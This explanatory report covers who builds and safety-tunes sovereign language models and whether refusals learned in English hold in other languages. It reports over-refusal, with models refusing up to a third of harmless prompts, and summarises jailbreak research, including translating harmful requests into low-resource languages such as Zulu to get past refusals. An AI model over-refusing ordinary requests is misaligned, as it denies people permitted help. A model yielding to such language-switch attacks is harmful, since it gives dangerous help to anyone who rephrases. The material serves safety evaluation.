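# Who aligns sovereign language models, and does safety tuning transfer across languages?

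## What is a sovereign language model, and how is a model taught to refuse?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A few companies in the United States and China make most of the widely used models, many of which are trained mostly on English text. A sovereign language model is one that institutions inside a country build or adapt to serve that country's languages, laws and customs, and to depend less on those companies.

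Any model that talks to the public also has to refuse some requests, such as one for help making a poison. Developers teach the model to refuse after it has learned to write, in a step called safety tuning, and most of their examples are in English. A Thai or Welsh speaker may therefore be relying on refusals that the model learned in another language.

### An unsettled label

Governments and companies both use the idea of sovereignty to promote language models. In January 2026 the head of Serbia's e-government services announced a national model as an instrument of "state sovereignty", as Kayser-Bril (2026) reports in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*. NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, tags multilingual models it has tuned itself "sovereign-ai", according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026).

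Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, went through academic papers, policy reports, industry memos and interviews, and concluded that no universally accepted definition exists. They settled on three criteria of their own:

1. Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically with close ties to a national AI programme or public money.
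2. The training data comes from local sources, or local curators choose it to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
3. The developers present the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred ones.

The definition is broad because the third criterion concerns how a model is presented, not how it is engineered. Chae and colleagues count the French company Mistral's largest model and Alibaba's Qwen2 as sovereign, although both compete worldwide. The label is also relative, since developers in Thailand now use a later Qwen model to build their own sovereign models.

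The Thai project *Typhoon-S* (Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai, 2026) instead defines a "sovereign setting" as one in which developers must keep control of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), data and training methods, and must understand them. *Thomson* (2026) defines sovereignty by whether transparent and publicly accountable principles govern the model. *Sovereign AI* (2025) applies the concept to whole countries, with four pillars: data, compute, models and norms.

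Much of the disagreement is over how much must be domestic. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) separates "harder" readings, in which every component is domestic, from "softer" ones, in which a government keeps some strategic control over what it imports. Companies mostly sell the softer kind. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found that few of the smaller companies selling sovereign products mean "fully domestic", and that most build on foreign foundations. The three criteria of Chae and colleagues allow this because they don't cover what the model is built on, which matters a good deal for safety.

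### Where refusals enter the training

Apertus, a Swiss model, is convenient for illustrating the training steps because it is fully open, meaning that its developers released the data and code along with the weights. Developers of an open-weight model release only the weights. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built the model with several partners.

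In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). Apertus was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the data in languages other than English. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. It may continue a dangerous question with a refusal if the training text makes that likely, but nobody has trained it to refuse. The Swiss team filtered toxic pages out of the data, which removes some harmful material but doesn't teach the model to decline requests.

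Developers first deliberately teach a model to refuse during supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. When a prompt is harmful, the good answer is a refusal. Such examples are a small part of the Swiss mixture of 4.2 million examples. The mixture includes 10,793 examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfil, 46,808 from an NVIDIA set that mixes ordinary chat with safety data, and 226 questions and answers on the Swiss AI Charter, the project's own statement of principles. Together these make up 1.4 percent of the mixture, though not all of them are safety data.

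Multilingual and regional data make up more than half of the Apertus mixture, but that portion includes neither CoCoNot nor the NVIDIA set. Romansh, a Swiss national language with about 60,000 speakers, has about 46,000 examples, nearly as many as the NVIDIA set. These are dictionary entries, sentence translations and exercises in telling the regional varieties apart, and none of them shows a refusal in Romansh. More generally, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes existing safety datasets as heavily centred on English, in culture as well as in language.

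Preference tuning follows, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues name refusal among its goals. Instead of copying one good answer, the model now learns from judgements about which answers are better. Developers can do this with or without a reward model:

- With a reward model, they first train a separate model to score answers. The language model then generates answers of its own, and training pushes it towards the high-scoring ones while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.
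- Without one, they use pairs of answers in which one carries the mark "better". Direct preference optimization, the usual method, makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse. It is cheaper and more stable, but a pair contains no information on how good either answer is, and training sometimes lowers the probability of both.

The Swiss team chose a method that keeps the scores and avoids generating new answers during training, which takes a lot of computation. The fine-tuned model wrote ten answers to each prompt in advance, and a scorer rated them. A candidate answer's reward was the share of those ten that it matched or beat, so an answer that scored at least as high as eight of them got 0.8. Training adjusted the candidate's probability until the change from its starting probability fitted the reward.

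Foreign models scored the answers. A ready-made reward model built on Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, scored those for about 380,000 uncontroversial prompts. For about 73,000 controversial prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B graded the answers against the Swiss AI Charter, whose fourth article covers harm and the refusal of harmful requests.

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens incoming prompts or outgoing answers so the operator can block the bad ones. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) uses WildGuard, an open-source guard model that judges whether a prompt is harmful and whether the answer refuses or complies. A guard doesn't change the language model's weights, so anyone who downloads them can run the model without the guard. A guard also needs training in the users' language before an operator can rely on it.

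### Three ways to build one, and what each inherits

Apertus was pretrained from scratch, which is the most expensive route, using up to 4,096 graphics processors. The model inherits no tuned behaviour, so every refusal has to come from the team's own later training stages, although a good deal of foreign judgement can enter there, for example through the graders. The team has since released a successor, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which handles images and audio and still has a training stage that aligns it to the charter.

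Few countries can pay to train a large model from scratch. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, reports that training Meta's Llama 3.1 family took 39.3 million processor-hours. A cheaper option is continued training, in which developers train a foreign open-weight model further on text in the national language. The Thai company SCBX made Typhoon-Llama3 this way, and the research centre AI Sweden made Nordic-Llama3, both from the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (weights).

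The safety tuning such a model inherits depends on which version its developers start from. Companies commonly publish both a base model, which has had no safety tuning, and a chat model, which has been trained to refuse some requests. Further training may weaken the chat model's refusals. Chae and colleagues tested this risk with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. They also found no documented safety measures for either Typhoon or the Swedish model, so a buyer could not tell from the documentation what protection remained.

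In *Typhoon-S*, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai deliberately start from base models, which have not been taught to refuse. One is Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base and the other is the Thai ThaiLLM-8B. The fine-tuning mixture has 200,000 general examples and 100,000 on using software tools, both centred on English, plus 40,000 in Thai. None of the three sets has safety as a stated purpose. A second stage trains the model to match the word-by-word probabilities of a stronger "teacher" model, partly on text the model being trained has written. It could learn some of the teacher's refusals this way, but only if the prompts include requests the teacher would refuse.

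The third route involves no new pretraining. Drayson, of Locai Labs and University College London, took NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a fully open model with 120 billion parameters, and gave it only further post-training, meaning the stages after pretraining. The training targeted Welsh, British cultural norms and better performance as an agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps. It took nine and a quarter hours on eight processors, or 74 processor-hours. Drayson offers the method as a template for any country.

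Jupiter-N inherits whatever safety tuning NVIDIA gave the original model. None of its nine training datasets is specifically about safety. To help preserve the old behaviour, training keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts only a small set of added ones. The training mixture also includes 15,000 examples from NVIDIA's own post-training data and fresh output from the unmodified model. On AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for agents, Jupiter-N scored 73.4 percent for harm against 78.6 for the original, and 53.8 against 55.4 when both models reasoned step by step first. The original safety tuning therefore seems to have survived, but so do its gaps, since both models have high harm scores. Whether the tuning holds in Welsh is unknown, because Drayson's Welsh tests cover only general knowledge and elementary science.

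### Low-resource languages

Drayson could train on the translated proceedings of the Welsh parliament, but many languages have far less to train on. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text and few tools for training models, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual classification, which sorts 2,485 languages into six classes. It measures plain text by counting Wikipedia pages, and labelled datasets by counting entries in two large catalogues. Labelled datasets are those to which people have added information such as translations or correct answers.

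| Class | What exists | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no digital text | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Greenlandic |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
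| 4 | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Dutch, Korean |
| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its class. According to Ivanova's figures, Yoruba has 47 million speakers and is in class 2, while Belarusian has 5.1 million and is in class 3. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, which had 29 million speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, with Somali, which had 18 million speakers but only 5,500 articles. The counts date from 2020, and some languages will have changed class since. They also cover data of every kind, so even a high class does not show that anyone has written safety examples in the language.

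### Measuring refusal

Testers mostly use three rates. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The attack success rate is the same share when the requests are worded to get past the safety tuning, for instance as a scene in a novel. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

Usage is looser than this in practice. Neuwinger and colleagues count any harmful prompt that draws an unsafe answer as a successful attack, whether or not the prompt is disguised. Ivanova computes compliance as one minus the refusal rate, so a garbled reply in a language the model barely handles counts as compliance. A judge that looks for unsafe content instead would probably count the same reply as safe.

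Testers need more than one of these rates. To see why, suppose a team sends a model 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English, then the same prompts in a second language with little training data. It also sends disguised versions of the harmful prompts.

| Invented results | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts answered | 10 of 200 (5%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Disguised harmful prompts answered | 24 of 200 (12%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
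| Harmless prompts refused | 12 of 200 (6%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |

On compliance alone, the model looks marginally safer in the second language, though a difference of two answers could easily be chance. The bottom row shows that its refusals are less selective there. In English, the model refused 202 undisguised prompts, of which 190 (94 percent) were harmful. In the second language it refused 322, of which only 192 (60 percent) were harmful. It refuses most prompts in that language, harmful or not, and a model that refused everything would have a perfect compliance rate of zero. These refusals also give limited protection, since the model still answers nearly half of the disguised requests.

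Real models also show the low-compliance, high-refusal pattern. Neuwinger and colleagues tested models on harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones in 60 languages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to 0.4 percent of the translated harmful prompts and refused 31.8 percent of the harmless ones. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 gave unsafe answers to 1.9 percent of the harmful prompts, down from 10.1 percent for its predecessor, but refused 25.1 percent of the harmless ones, up from 10.2 percent.

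The over-refusal figures are probably too high. Neuwinger and colleagues made the harmless prompts by swapping innocent terms into the harmful ones, and human raters agreed that the result was harmless in only 65 percent of cases. But on the same prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B matched GPT-OSS-20B's 0.4 percent rate of unsafe answers and refused only 3.5 percent of the harmless prompts, so a model can give few unsafe answers without refusing so many harmless requests.

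## Who does the safety work on sovereign models?

A sovereign model's own developers usually do the safety work, relying heavily on data, models and judgements from abroad. How much they add themselves varies widely. The Polish project PLLuM hired and trained people to write and judge sensitive prompts in Polish. The Thai and Welsh projects from the previous section added no dataset with safety as its stated purpose.

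### How PLLuM made its own safety data

PLLuM (short for Polish Large Language Model) is a family of 18 open-weight models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Six Polish research institutions, led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology, built it with money from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025, *PLLuM*). Work began in earnest in early 2024, and the first public models came out a year later. Model security was one of the project's seven main tasks, and the consortium had separate committees for ethics and quality.

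The Polish consortium trained a model from scratch, which wrote good Polish but made up a lot of facts. All the released models start from weights by Meta or Mistral. The consortium chose base models, so the released versions inherited no safety tuning. It had to teach every refusal itself, mainly through preference tuning.

Most preference datasets are in English, so the easy option was to translate them. The team tried this with machine translation, then used two large foreign models to correct the errors. After people checked the results, the team kept only about 5 percent of the translated examples, because the others had changed in meaning or were in odd Polish. That figure reflects the translation systems of the time and the team's own standards, so a project starting today might keep more.

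The team also rejected two safety datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, on licensing grounds because they contained answers from ChatGPT. A national project that wants to avoid licensing problems may therefore have to do without the most relevant data.

A team of 33 trained annotators from the consortium's member institutions wrote most of the prompts by hand. These covered ten types of task, including ordinary requests for things such as emails and recipes, questions about government services, and contested subjects in Polish public life. Some prompts dealt with addiction or psychological abuse, and others were designed to draw out harmful or prejudiced answers. The team added localised English prompts, paraphrases by language models and questions from an existing Polish dataset.

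The team then used open-weight models, most of them foreign, to generate several answers to each prompt. It sometimes instructed the models to give biased, misleading or incoherent answers, so that the annotators would have bad ones to rate low.

The judging began in September 2024. About 40 percent of the annotators were the consortium's own researchers and specialists, and the rest were contractors it picked from 70 applicants. Each one first judged 100 examples for which experts had already set the answers, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough went on to the actual annotation.

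Contractors saw only neutral prompts, while all controversial, toxic or adversarial ones went to staff of NASK, a national research institute, who had extra training in ethical annotation and safety auditing. This spared the contractors distressing material and gave the difficult judgements to people who knew the legal background. It also gave one institute a lot of influence over what counts as a good Polish answer to a sensitive question.

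### How a judgement became training data

Annotators judged single answers in two ways:

- **Ranking.** The annotator put four answers in order, from best to worst, mainly by correctness and helpfulness. Safety, fairness and style served to separate answers that were otherwise close. If all four were poor, the annotator could write a better one.
- **Rating.** The annotator scored an answer from 1 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: correctness, language quality, safety, fairness, verbosity, coherence and helpfulness.

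The team then converted these judgements into pairs. A ranking of four answers gives up to six pairs, or up to ten if the annotator added a fifth answer. For ratings, the team treated the answer with the higher average score across the seven dimensions as the preferred one.

The October 2024 version had 57,374 pairs and included about 10,000 controversial or sensitive examples. Kocoń and colleagues also give a total of 100,000 for the preference dataset, which may include later additions. Rankings supplied 55,067 of the pairs, and ratings on the seven-part scale supplied the other 2,307, or 4 percent.

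As described, neither method gives safety much weight. In an invented example, an answer with clear, accurate instructions for a crime scores 1 for safety and 5 on the other six dimensions, for an average of 4.4. A polite refusal might score 1 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and verbosity, and 5 on the other four, for an average of 4.1. The criminal instructions would then enter the training data as the better answer. Annotators could also skip up to 40 percent of ranking tasks, so some of the hardest prompts may have dropped out.

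The test results suggest that such mishaps were rare, or at least that they did little damage. The consortium attacked its models with 18,656 harmful prompts, using ten techniques for getting past refusals, and measured over-refusal with 9,724 harmless ones. Kocoń and colleagues report these rates for the models before and after preference tuning:

| PLLuM model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after |
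|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 78.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| 12 billion | 77.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 8×7 billion | 70.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 8.7% |
| 70 billion | 70.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% |

Nearly all of the models' resistance therefore came from the preference stage. After the earlier fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, they still answered most of the attacks, and the consortium published those versions too. The low rates after the preference stage probably overstate the models' safety, since the developers also designed the test and a determined attacker would try other techniques. But the fall from over 70 percent to about 1 percent is too large for those limitations to explain.

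The safety data may not have needed to be Polish. The team compared training on English preference data, on its own Polish data with and without duplicates, and on a mixture of Polish and English. The Polish corpus gave the best results overall, and the team used it alone for the final models. The models trained on English or mixed data were competitive on safety, but they fell short because they made mistakes in Polish, phrased things unnaturally or missed the Polish context. A project with less money could reasonably conclude that English data will teach a model to refuse well enough, though the refusals may be clumsily worded.

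The consortium added a guard model called Guard. Its main classifier drew on almost 690,000 Polish examples of harmful and neutral text. An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 test items, which the developers never used for training, and linguists tried by hand to make each new release fail. Guard caught 92 percent of the adversarial items it should have flagged. The board's involvement is unusual, because developers of sovereign models otherwise tend to test their own models.

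### Five projects side by side

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus themselves. They ran safety benchmarks and spot tests for particular harms, and defined nine classes of risk, including enabling discrimination and responding badly to talk of self-harm. They also recorded faults they found in existing safety tests.

In Singapore, the national programme AI Singapore develops SEA-LION v4.8, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, with support from the National Research Foundation. The developers test safety with SEA-SafeguardBench, which has five authors, three of whom also worked on SEA-LION. The test measures whether a model can recognise culturally inappropriate prompts and answers, which is a different skill from refusing to answer.

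For Typhoon-S, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai report fourteen scores for conversation, instruction following, knowledge, mathematics, coding and tool use, but none for safety. Drayson, the developer of Jupiter-N, did test it for safety, using AgentHarm, which came from a public body, the UK AI Safety Institute.

| Project | Builder and funder | Starting model | Source of safety data | Safety tester | People (all roles) |
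|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM, Poland | Six research institutions; Ministry of Digital Affairs | Base models from Meta and Mistral | Its own Polish preference corpus | The consortium, plus an ethics board for Guard | 33 prompt writers; about 100 authors |
| Apertus, Switzerland | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, all public institutions | None | Existing datasets, with Meta and Alibaba models as scorers | The developers | 102 named |
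| SEA-LION v4.8, Singapore | AI Singapore; National Research Foundation | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 | No separate safety set described; an NVIDIA teacher model | The developers | 41 named |
| Typhoon-S, Thailand | SCB 10X, a company | Alibaba's Qwen3, directly or through ThaiLLM | No set with safety as its stated purpose; a Qwen teacher model | No safety test in the suite | 2 authors |
| Jupiter-N, UK | Locai Labs and University College London; no funder stated | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super | No safety set; NVIDIA's earlier tuning | The developer | 1 author |

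The last column doesn't count safety staff, so it can't show whether sovereign projects have few of them, as people often say. PLLuM's 33 annotators wrote prompts on every subject, including recipes. Fourteen of the project's authors work at NASK, but that doesn't show what they worked on, and the author list may not include the contractors who judged answers. The 102 people behind Apertus include supercomputing engineers and two advisers from a law firm. Neither AI Singapore nor Drayson gives a figure for people working on safety, and a sole author may have had help.

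The claim is plausible for the smallest projects and unproven for the others. Comparing these projects with a frontier laboratory such as Anthropic or OpenAI would require counting safety roles the same way at both, and author lists don't provide such a count.

The safety work a team did, such as writing sensitive prompts in the national language and attacking the finished model in that language, is better evidence than the team's size. PLLuM's developers did both. Drayson reports neither for Welsh, and acknowledges that Jupiter-N's Welsh output has not yet had extensive human review. A few fluent speakers could close some of that gap in a few weeks. PLLuM's annotators started in September 2024, and the version of the corpus with 57,374 pairs was ready by 22 October.

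### Borrowed safety tuning

A small team can borrow safety tuning by starting from a model that already refuses harmful requests, training on examples that others wrote, or using a stronger model as a teacher or judge. Most of these projects combine at least two of these methods, so it is hard to tell where a given refusal came from.

Typhoon-S depends on Alibaba at almost every step. Its starting model, ThaiLLM-8B, is Alibaba's Qwen3 base model further trained on 64 billion tokens of Thai text. SCB 10X added 40,000 Thai examples, but some of the prompts are translations of questions that real users had asked a chatbot in English. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters generated the answers and scored them to help filter them. For the last stage of training, the developers used another Qwen model as the teacher.

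Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai trained a small model without any Thai data and tested how well it followed precise instructions in Thai. It scored 57 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 73 percent after learning from a teacher model, compared with 76 percent for a model trained on Thai data throughout. The ability to follow instructions evidently transferred from English examples to Thai, but the experiment didn't test whether refusals would too.

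SEA-LION v4.8 has a similar relationship with NVIDIA. AI Singapore continued training Nemotron 3 models, then used a much larger Nemotron to correct their answers token by token. It then merged the results with NVIDIA's finished models, blending the two sets of weights into one. Merging may be the most direct way to borrow safety tuning, since it can bring in another company's refusals without anyone writing new ones.

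Drayson, by contrast, aimed to preserve the original model's behaviour, and 22 percent of Jupiter-N's training examples were that model's own output. The Welsh conversations came from NVIDIA's instruction data, translated by a Qwen model. Drayson doesn't report how many of them are refusals, and there may be very few. Before translation, a filter removed 64,157 examples in which the model referred to its own identity. Refusals often begin with the model describing itself as an AI, so the filter could have removed many of them.

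Even PLLuM relied a good deal on foreign models, which generated many of the answers that its annotators ranked. In the final safety tests, a Mistral model generated the prompts, and a guard model from Meta classified the answers as safe or unsafe. But Polish annotators decided which answers the model should learn to prefer, while Apertus used the Meta and Alibaba scorers for that.

A foreign model can be good at judging whether an answer is safe and still be a poor judge of its overall quality. During development, PLLuM's team used Meta's Llama 3.1 as an automatic judge and compared its verdicts with those of people. The verdicts matched in 98 percent of cases on whether PLLuM had wrongly given harmful content, and in every case on whether it had wrongly refused. Agreement was much lower on factual accuracy, at 78 percent, and on conciseness, at 63 percent. Polish is a fairly well-resourced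 language, and the same judge might do much worse in Burmese.

An American or Chinese company therefore teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, the national team teaches it the language, and whoever deploys it is supposed to check that the combination works. This division of labour avoids a lot of duplicated effort, but it can leave nobody responsible for some safety checks. NVIDIA officially supports seven languages in Nemotron 3 Super, and Welsh isn't one of them, so the company had little reason to check refusals in Welsh. Drayson added the Welsh but reported no safety test in it. That leaves the check to the first organisation that deploys the model to Welsh speakers, which may not know that it still needs doing.

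### The case for small teams

The most obvious reason developers work this way is money. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai point out that training OLMo 3, a fully open model, took several months on 1,024 high-end processors and cost $2.75 million. Their recipe turns a base model into an assistant in about two days on eight processors. They describe sovereign projects as short of expertise as well as computing power, and one of their aims was to avoid complicated preference tuning.

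That is a sensible way to save resources for a project whose main aim is a model that follows instructions in Thai. It looks riskier given PLLuM's results, because the Polish models learned to refuse during preference tuning. Learning from a teacher model could be a less expensive substitute, provided that someone adds harmful prompts to the training data. A tight budget doesn't explain the lack of any safety test, because a team that can afford to report fourteen scores can probably afford to add one for safety.

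Another reason is that some models are built for research. SCB 10X labels its Typhoon-S models research previews and wanted to find out how far a minimal recipe could go. People don't expect an experiment to have the safeguards of a public service, but anyone can download the weights and use them for other purposes, and other developers may copy the recipe. If other countries use Jupiter-N as a template, as Drayson suggests, they'll also copy its lack of safety data and of safety tests in the new language.

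Most of these models are also much weaker than the best commercial ones. A model that knows little about chemistry can't give a would-be poisoner much help, so it seems reasonable to spend less on preventing the most catastrophic risks. I don't think that reasoning extends much further, because even a weak model can encourage self-harm or repeat a slur.

A model that is weak in general can still be good at a particular task. On a test of Thai legal questions, a 4-billion-parameter model that SCB 10X had trained for such questions scored 19 percent, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 29 percent. When both could search and read legal documents, a version of the small model trained to do so scored 78 percent and GPT-5 scored 75 percent. When a national team moves to a newer foreign base model, it gains new abilities with little effort, but its safety work in the national language doesn't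 advance.

Finally, developers rely on whoever deploys the model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues advise that organisations should use Apertus only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". There is good reason for this, since a school and a hospital need different limits and the Swiss team can't foresee every use. Deployers can also inspect far more of Apertus than of most models because it is fully open. But a local council that wants a chatbot will rarely have as many specialists as the two technical universities and the supercomputing centre that built Apertus, so it will find multilingual safety testing harder than they do.

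PLLuM's consortium took on more of the deployer's safety work by building Guard, but anyone who runs the model without Guard has only the model's own refusals to rely on. For projects whose models got their refusal behavior from a foreign model, safety then depends heavily on whether that behavior holds outside English. PLLuM's developers had reason to doubt that it does, because attacks on one of the Meta models they tested succeeded far more often in Polish than in English.

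## Do refusals learned in English hold in other languages?

PLLuM's experience with Polish was not unusual. Since 2023, researchers have sent many models the same harmful requests in several languages, and most of the models refused less reliably outside English. The size of the drop depends heavily on the language. In one early test, GPT-4 consistently refused in Italian but complied with more than half of the requests in Zulu. A few recent models, however, are safer in Korean or Bengali than in English.

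### The first tests

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, took 520 harmful instructions in English and put them into twelve other languages with Google Translate. They sent each version to OpenAI's GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. They then sorted the answers by hand into those that engaged with the request, those that refused it, and those too unclear to count as either. These are the results for nine of the languages:

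| Language | Engaged with the request | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Chinese | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |

The paper is better known for a higher figure, 79 percent, which is the share of requests the model engaged with in at least one of the four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). This figure describes the risk from someone who tries all four. For someone who asks once in Zulu, the figure is 53 percent.

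GPT-4 refused only 5 percent of the requests in Hmong, but most of its answers were unclear and didn't address the request. Often it just identified the language or translated the request into English. This kept the number of harmful answers down without any help from safety tuning, and a model better at Hmong might have given many more.

Machine translation could account for some of these failures. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by having native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0 percent of the prompts in English, 3.6 percent in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and 10.2 percent in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The rates for the older ChatGPT model were 0.6, 4.3 and 14.9 percent. Both teams tested GPT-4 in Bengali and found nearly the same rate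 (13.3 and 12.7 percent), although their prompts and translators differed.

When Deng and colleagues added a jailbreak prompt in English, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 28 percent of the English requests and to an average of 41 percent of those in other languages. It no longer did clearly worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The researchers suspect that the jailbreak prompt had such a strong effect that the language of the request mattered less.

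### How much safety tuning helped

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, found a similar gap in GPT-4. Among relevant answers, at most 2 percent were harmful in each of nine high-resource languages, compared with 25 to 38 percent in the low-resource ones. Leaving out irrelevant answers makes these rates look higher than those of the other two teams. In Igbo, 72 percent of the answers were relevant and 38 percent of those were harmful, so about 27 percent of all requests drew a harmful answer.

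They then tested whether more safety tuning would close the gap. They machine-translated an English safety dataset and used it to train the 7-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2. The training and testing covered five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian. For comparison, they also tested the chat version, which Meta had tuned itself.

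| Harmful share of relevant answers | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After fine-tuning on translated safety data | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After further training with a reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning lowered the harmful share by 20 points in the high-resource languages but by only 10 in the low-resource ones, even though the training data included those languages. The reward-model stage came after fine-tuning and undid some of the gain, so it probably wasn't a good test of that method. Meta's tuning worked much better, but it too helped less in the low-resource languages, with a drop of 23 points against 42. (Shen and colleagues give the larger drop as 44.8 points, apparently because they subtracted from the low-resource starting rate.)

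The irrelevant answers complicate this result as well. Meta's chat version addressed the request 91 percent of the time in high-resource languages but only 37 percent of the time in low-resource ones. It therefore gave harmful answers to roughly 32 percent of all requests in high-resource languages and 21 percent in low-resource ones. In Hausa or Igbo, it was less likely to refuse a harmful request when it understood the request, but it was also much less able to help with requests of any kind.

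That limited ability is a poor safeguard, because national developers aim to improve it. If a team improves a model's Igbo but not its refusals in Igbo, some of the irrelevant answers could become harmful.

### Where English training does carry over

Some behaviour transfers between languages much more easily. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) made several multilingual models less toxic using only English data. They used direct preference optimization on 24,576 pairs of text continuations, one toxic and one not. They then gave each model about 1,000 openings likely to lead to toxic text, in 17 languages, had it continue each opening 25 times, and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic.

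For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the share fell from 46.8 percent to 3.9 percent. It fell proportionally less in larger models, from 64.2 to 20.1 percent for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and from 56.8 to 23.2 percent for the multilingual Aya-23. Li and colleagues think this is because they adjusted less than 2 percent of the larger models' parameters.

The tuning made the continuations less fluent and, in the larger models, less varied. The experiment covered no low-resource languages, because the authors chose languages that their automatic toxicity scorer supported. Among the 17 languages tested, mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

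Avoiding toxic text is a different task from refusing a harmful request, because the model only has to continue a passage without abusive language. After the tuning, mGPT continued a Spanish death threat against gay people with what reads like a news report about the deaths of some young people, which is less toxic but isn't a refusal.

To refuse properly, a model has to recognise what the person wants, decline to provide it, and still answer similar requests that are harmless. Polite and accurate instructions for making a poison contain no toxic language, so a toxicity scorer would probably pass them. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research that found limited transfer for refusals. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) lists this difference among the things still to be explained.

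Improvements in general answer quality also carry over to some extent. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tuned Aya 23, which had no earlier preference tuning, on 50,000 prompts that were either all in English or spread over five languages. GPT-4 Turbo compared the tuned model's answers with the original's. In languages absent from the training data, the tuned model won up to 46.3 percent of comparisons after English-only training and 54.9 percent after training in five languages.

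The judge could also declare a tie, so a win rate of 46.3 percent can still mean a slight improvement. The total number of prompts was the same, which suggests that a team with a fixed budget should spread it over several languages. Training in which a reward model scored answers the model generated during training transferred better than direct preference optimization, by up to 8.3 points. None of this tested refusals, and a model can become more helpful in Turkish without getting better at recognising dangerous requests in Turkish.

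The best evidence that refusals transfer is probably PLLuM's own comparison, in which models trained on English preference data were competitive on safety in Polish. GPT-4's refusals in Italian also suggest transfer, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Italian its safety data contained. Safety training in English seems likely to protect speakers of well-resourced European languages fairly well, but there is much less reason to expect this for speakers of Hausa or Kannada.

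### West African and Indian languages

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in four West African languages in January 2026. The model refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers.

Those figures probably exaggerate the gap. Each language had only 14 requests, so a single answer moves the rate by 7 percentage points. The English requests were blunt, while Faruna gave the others a cultural setting that could have made them look more innocent in any language. The scoring program also searched for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have counted refusals written in Yoruba or Hausa as compliance. Faruna acknowledges the scoring problem but documents one harmful answer in each of the four languages, so the gap is unlikely to be purely measurement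 error.

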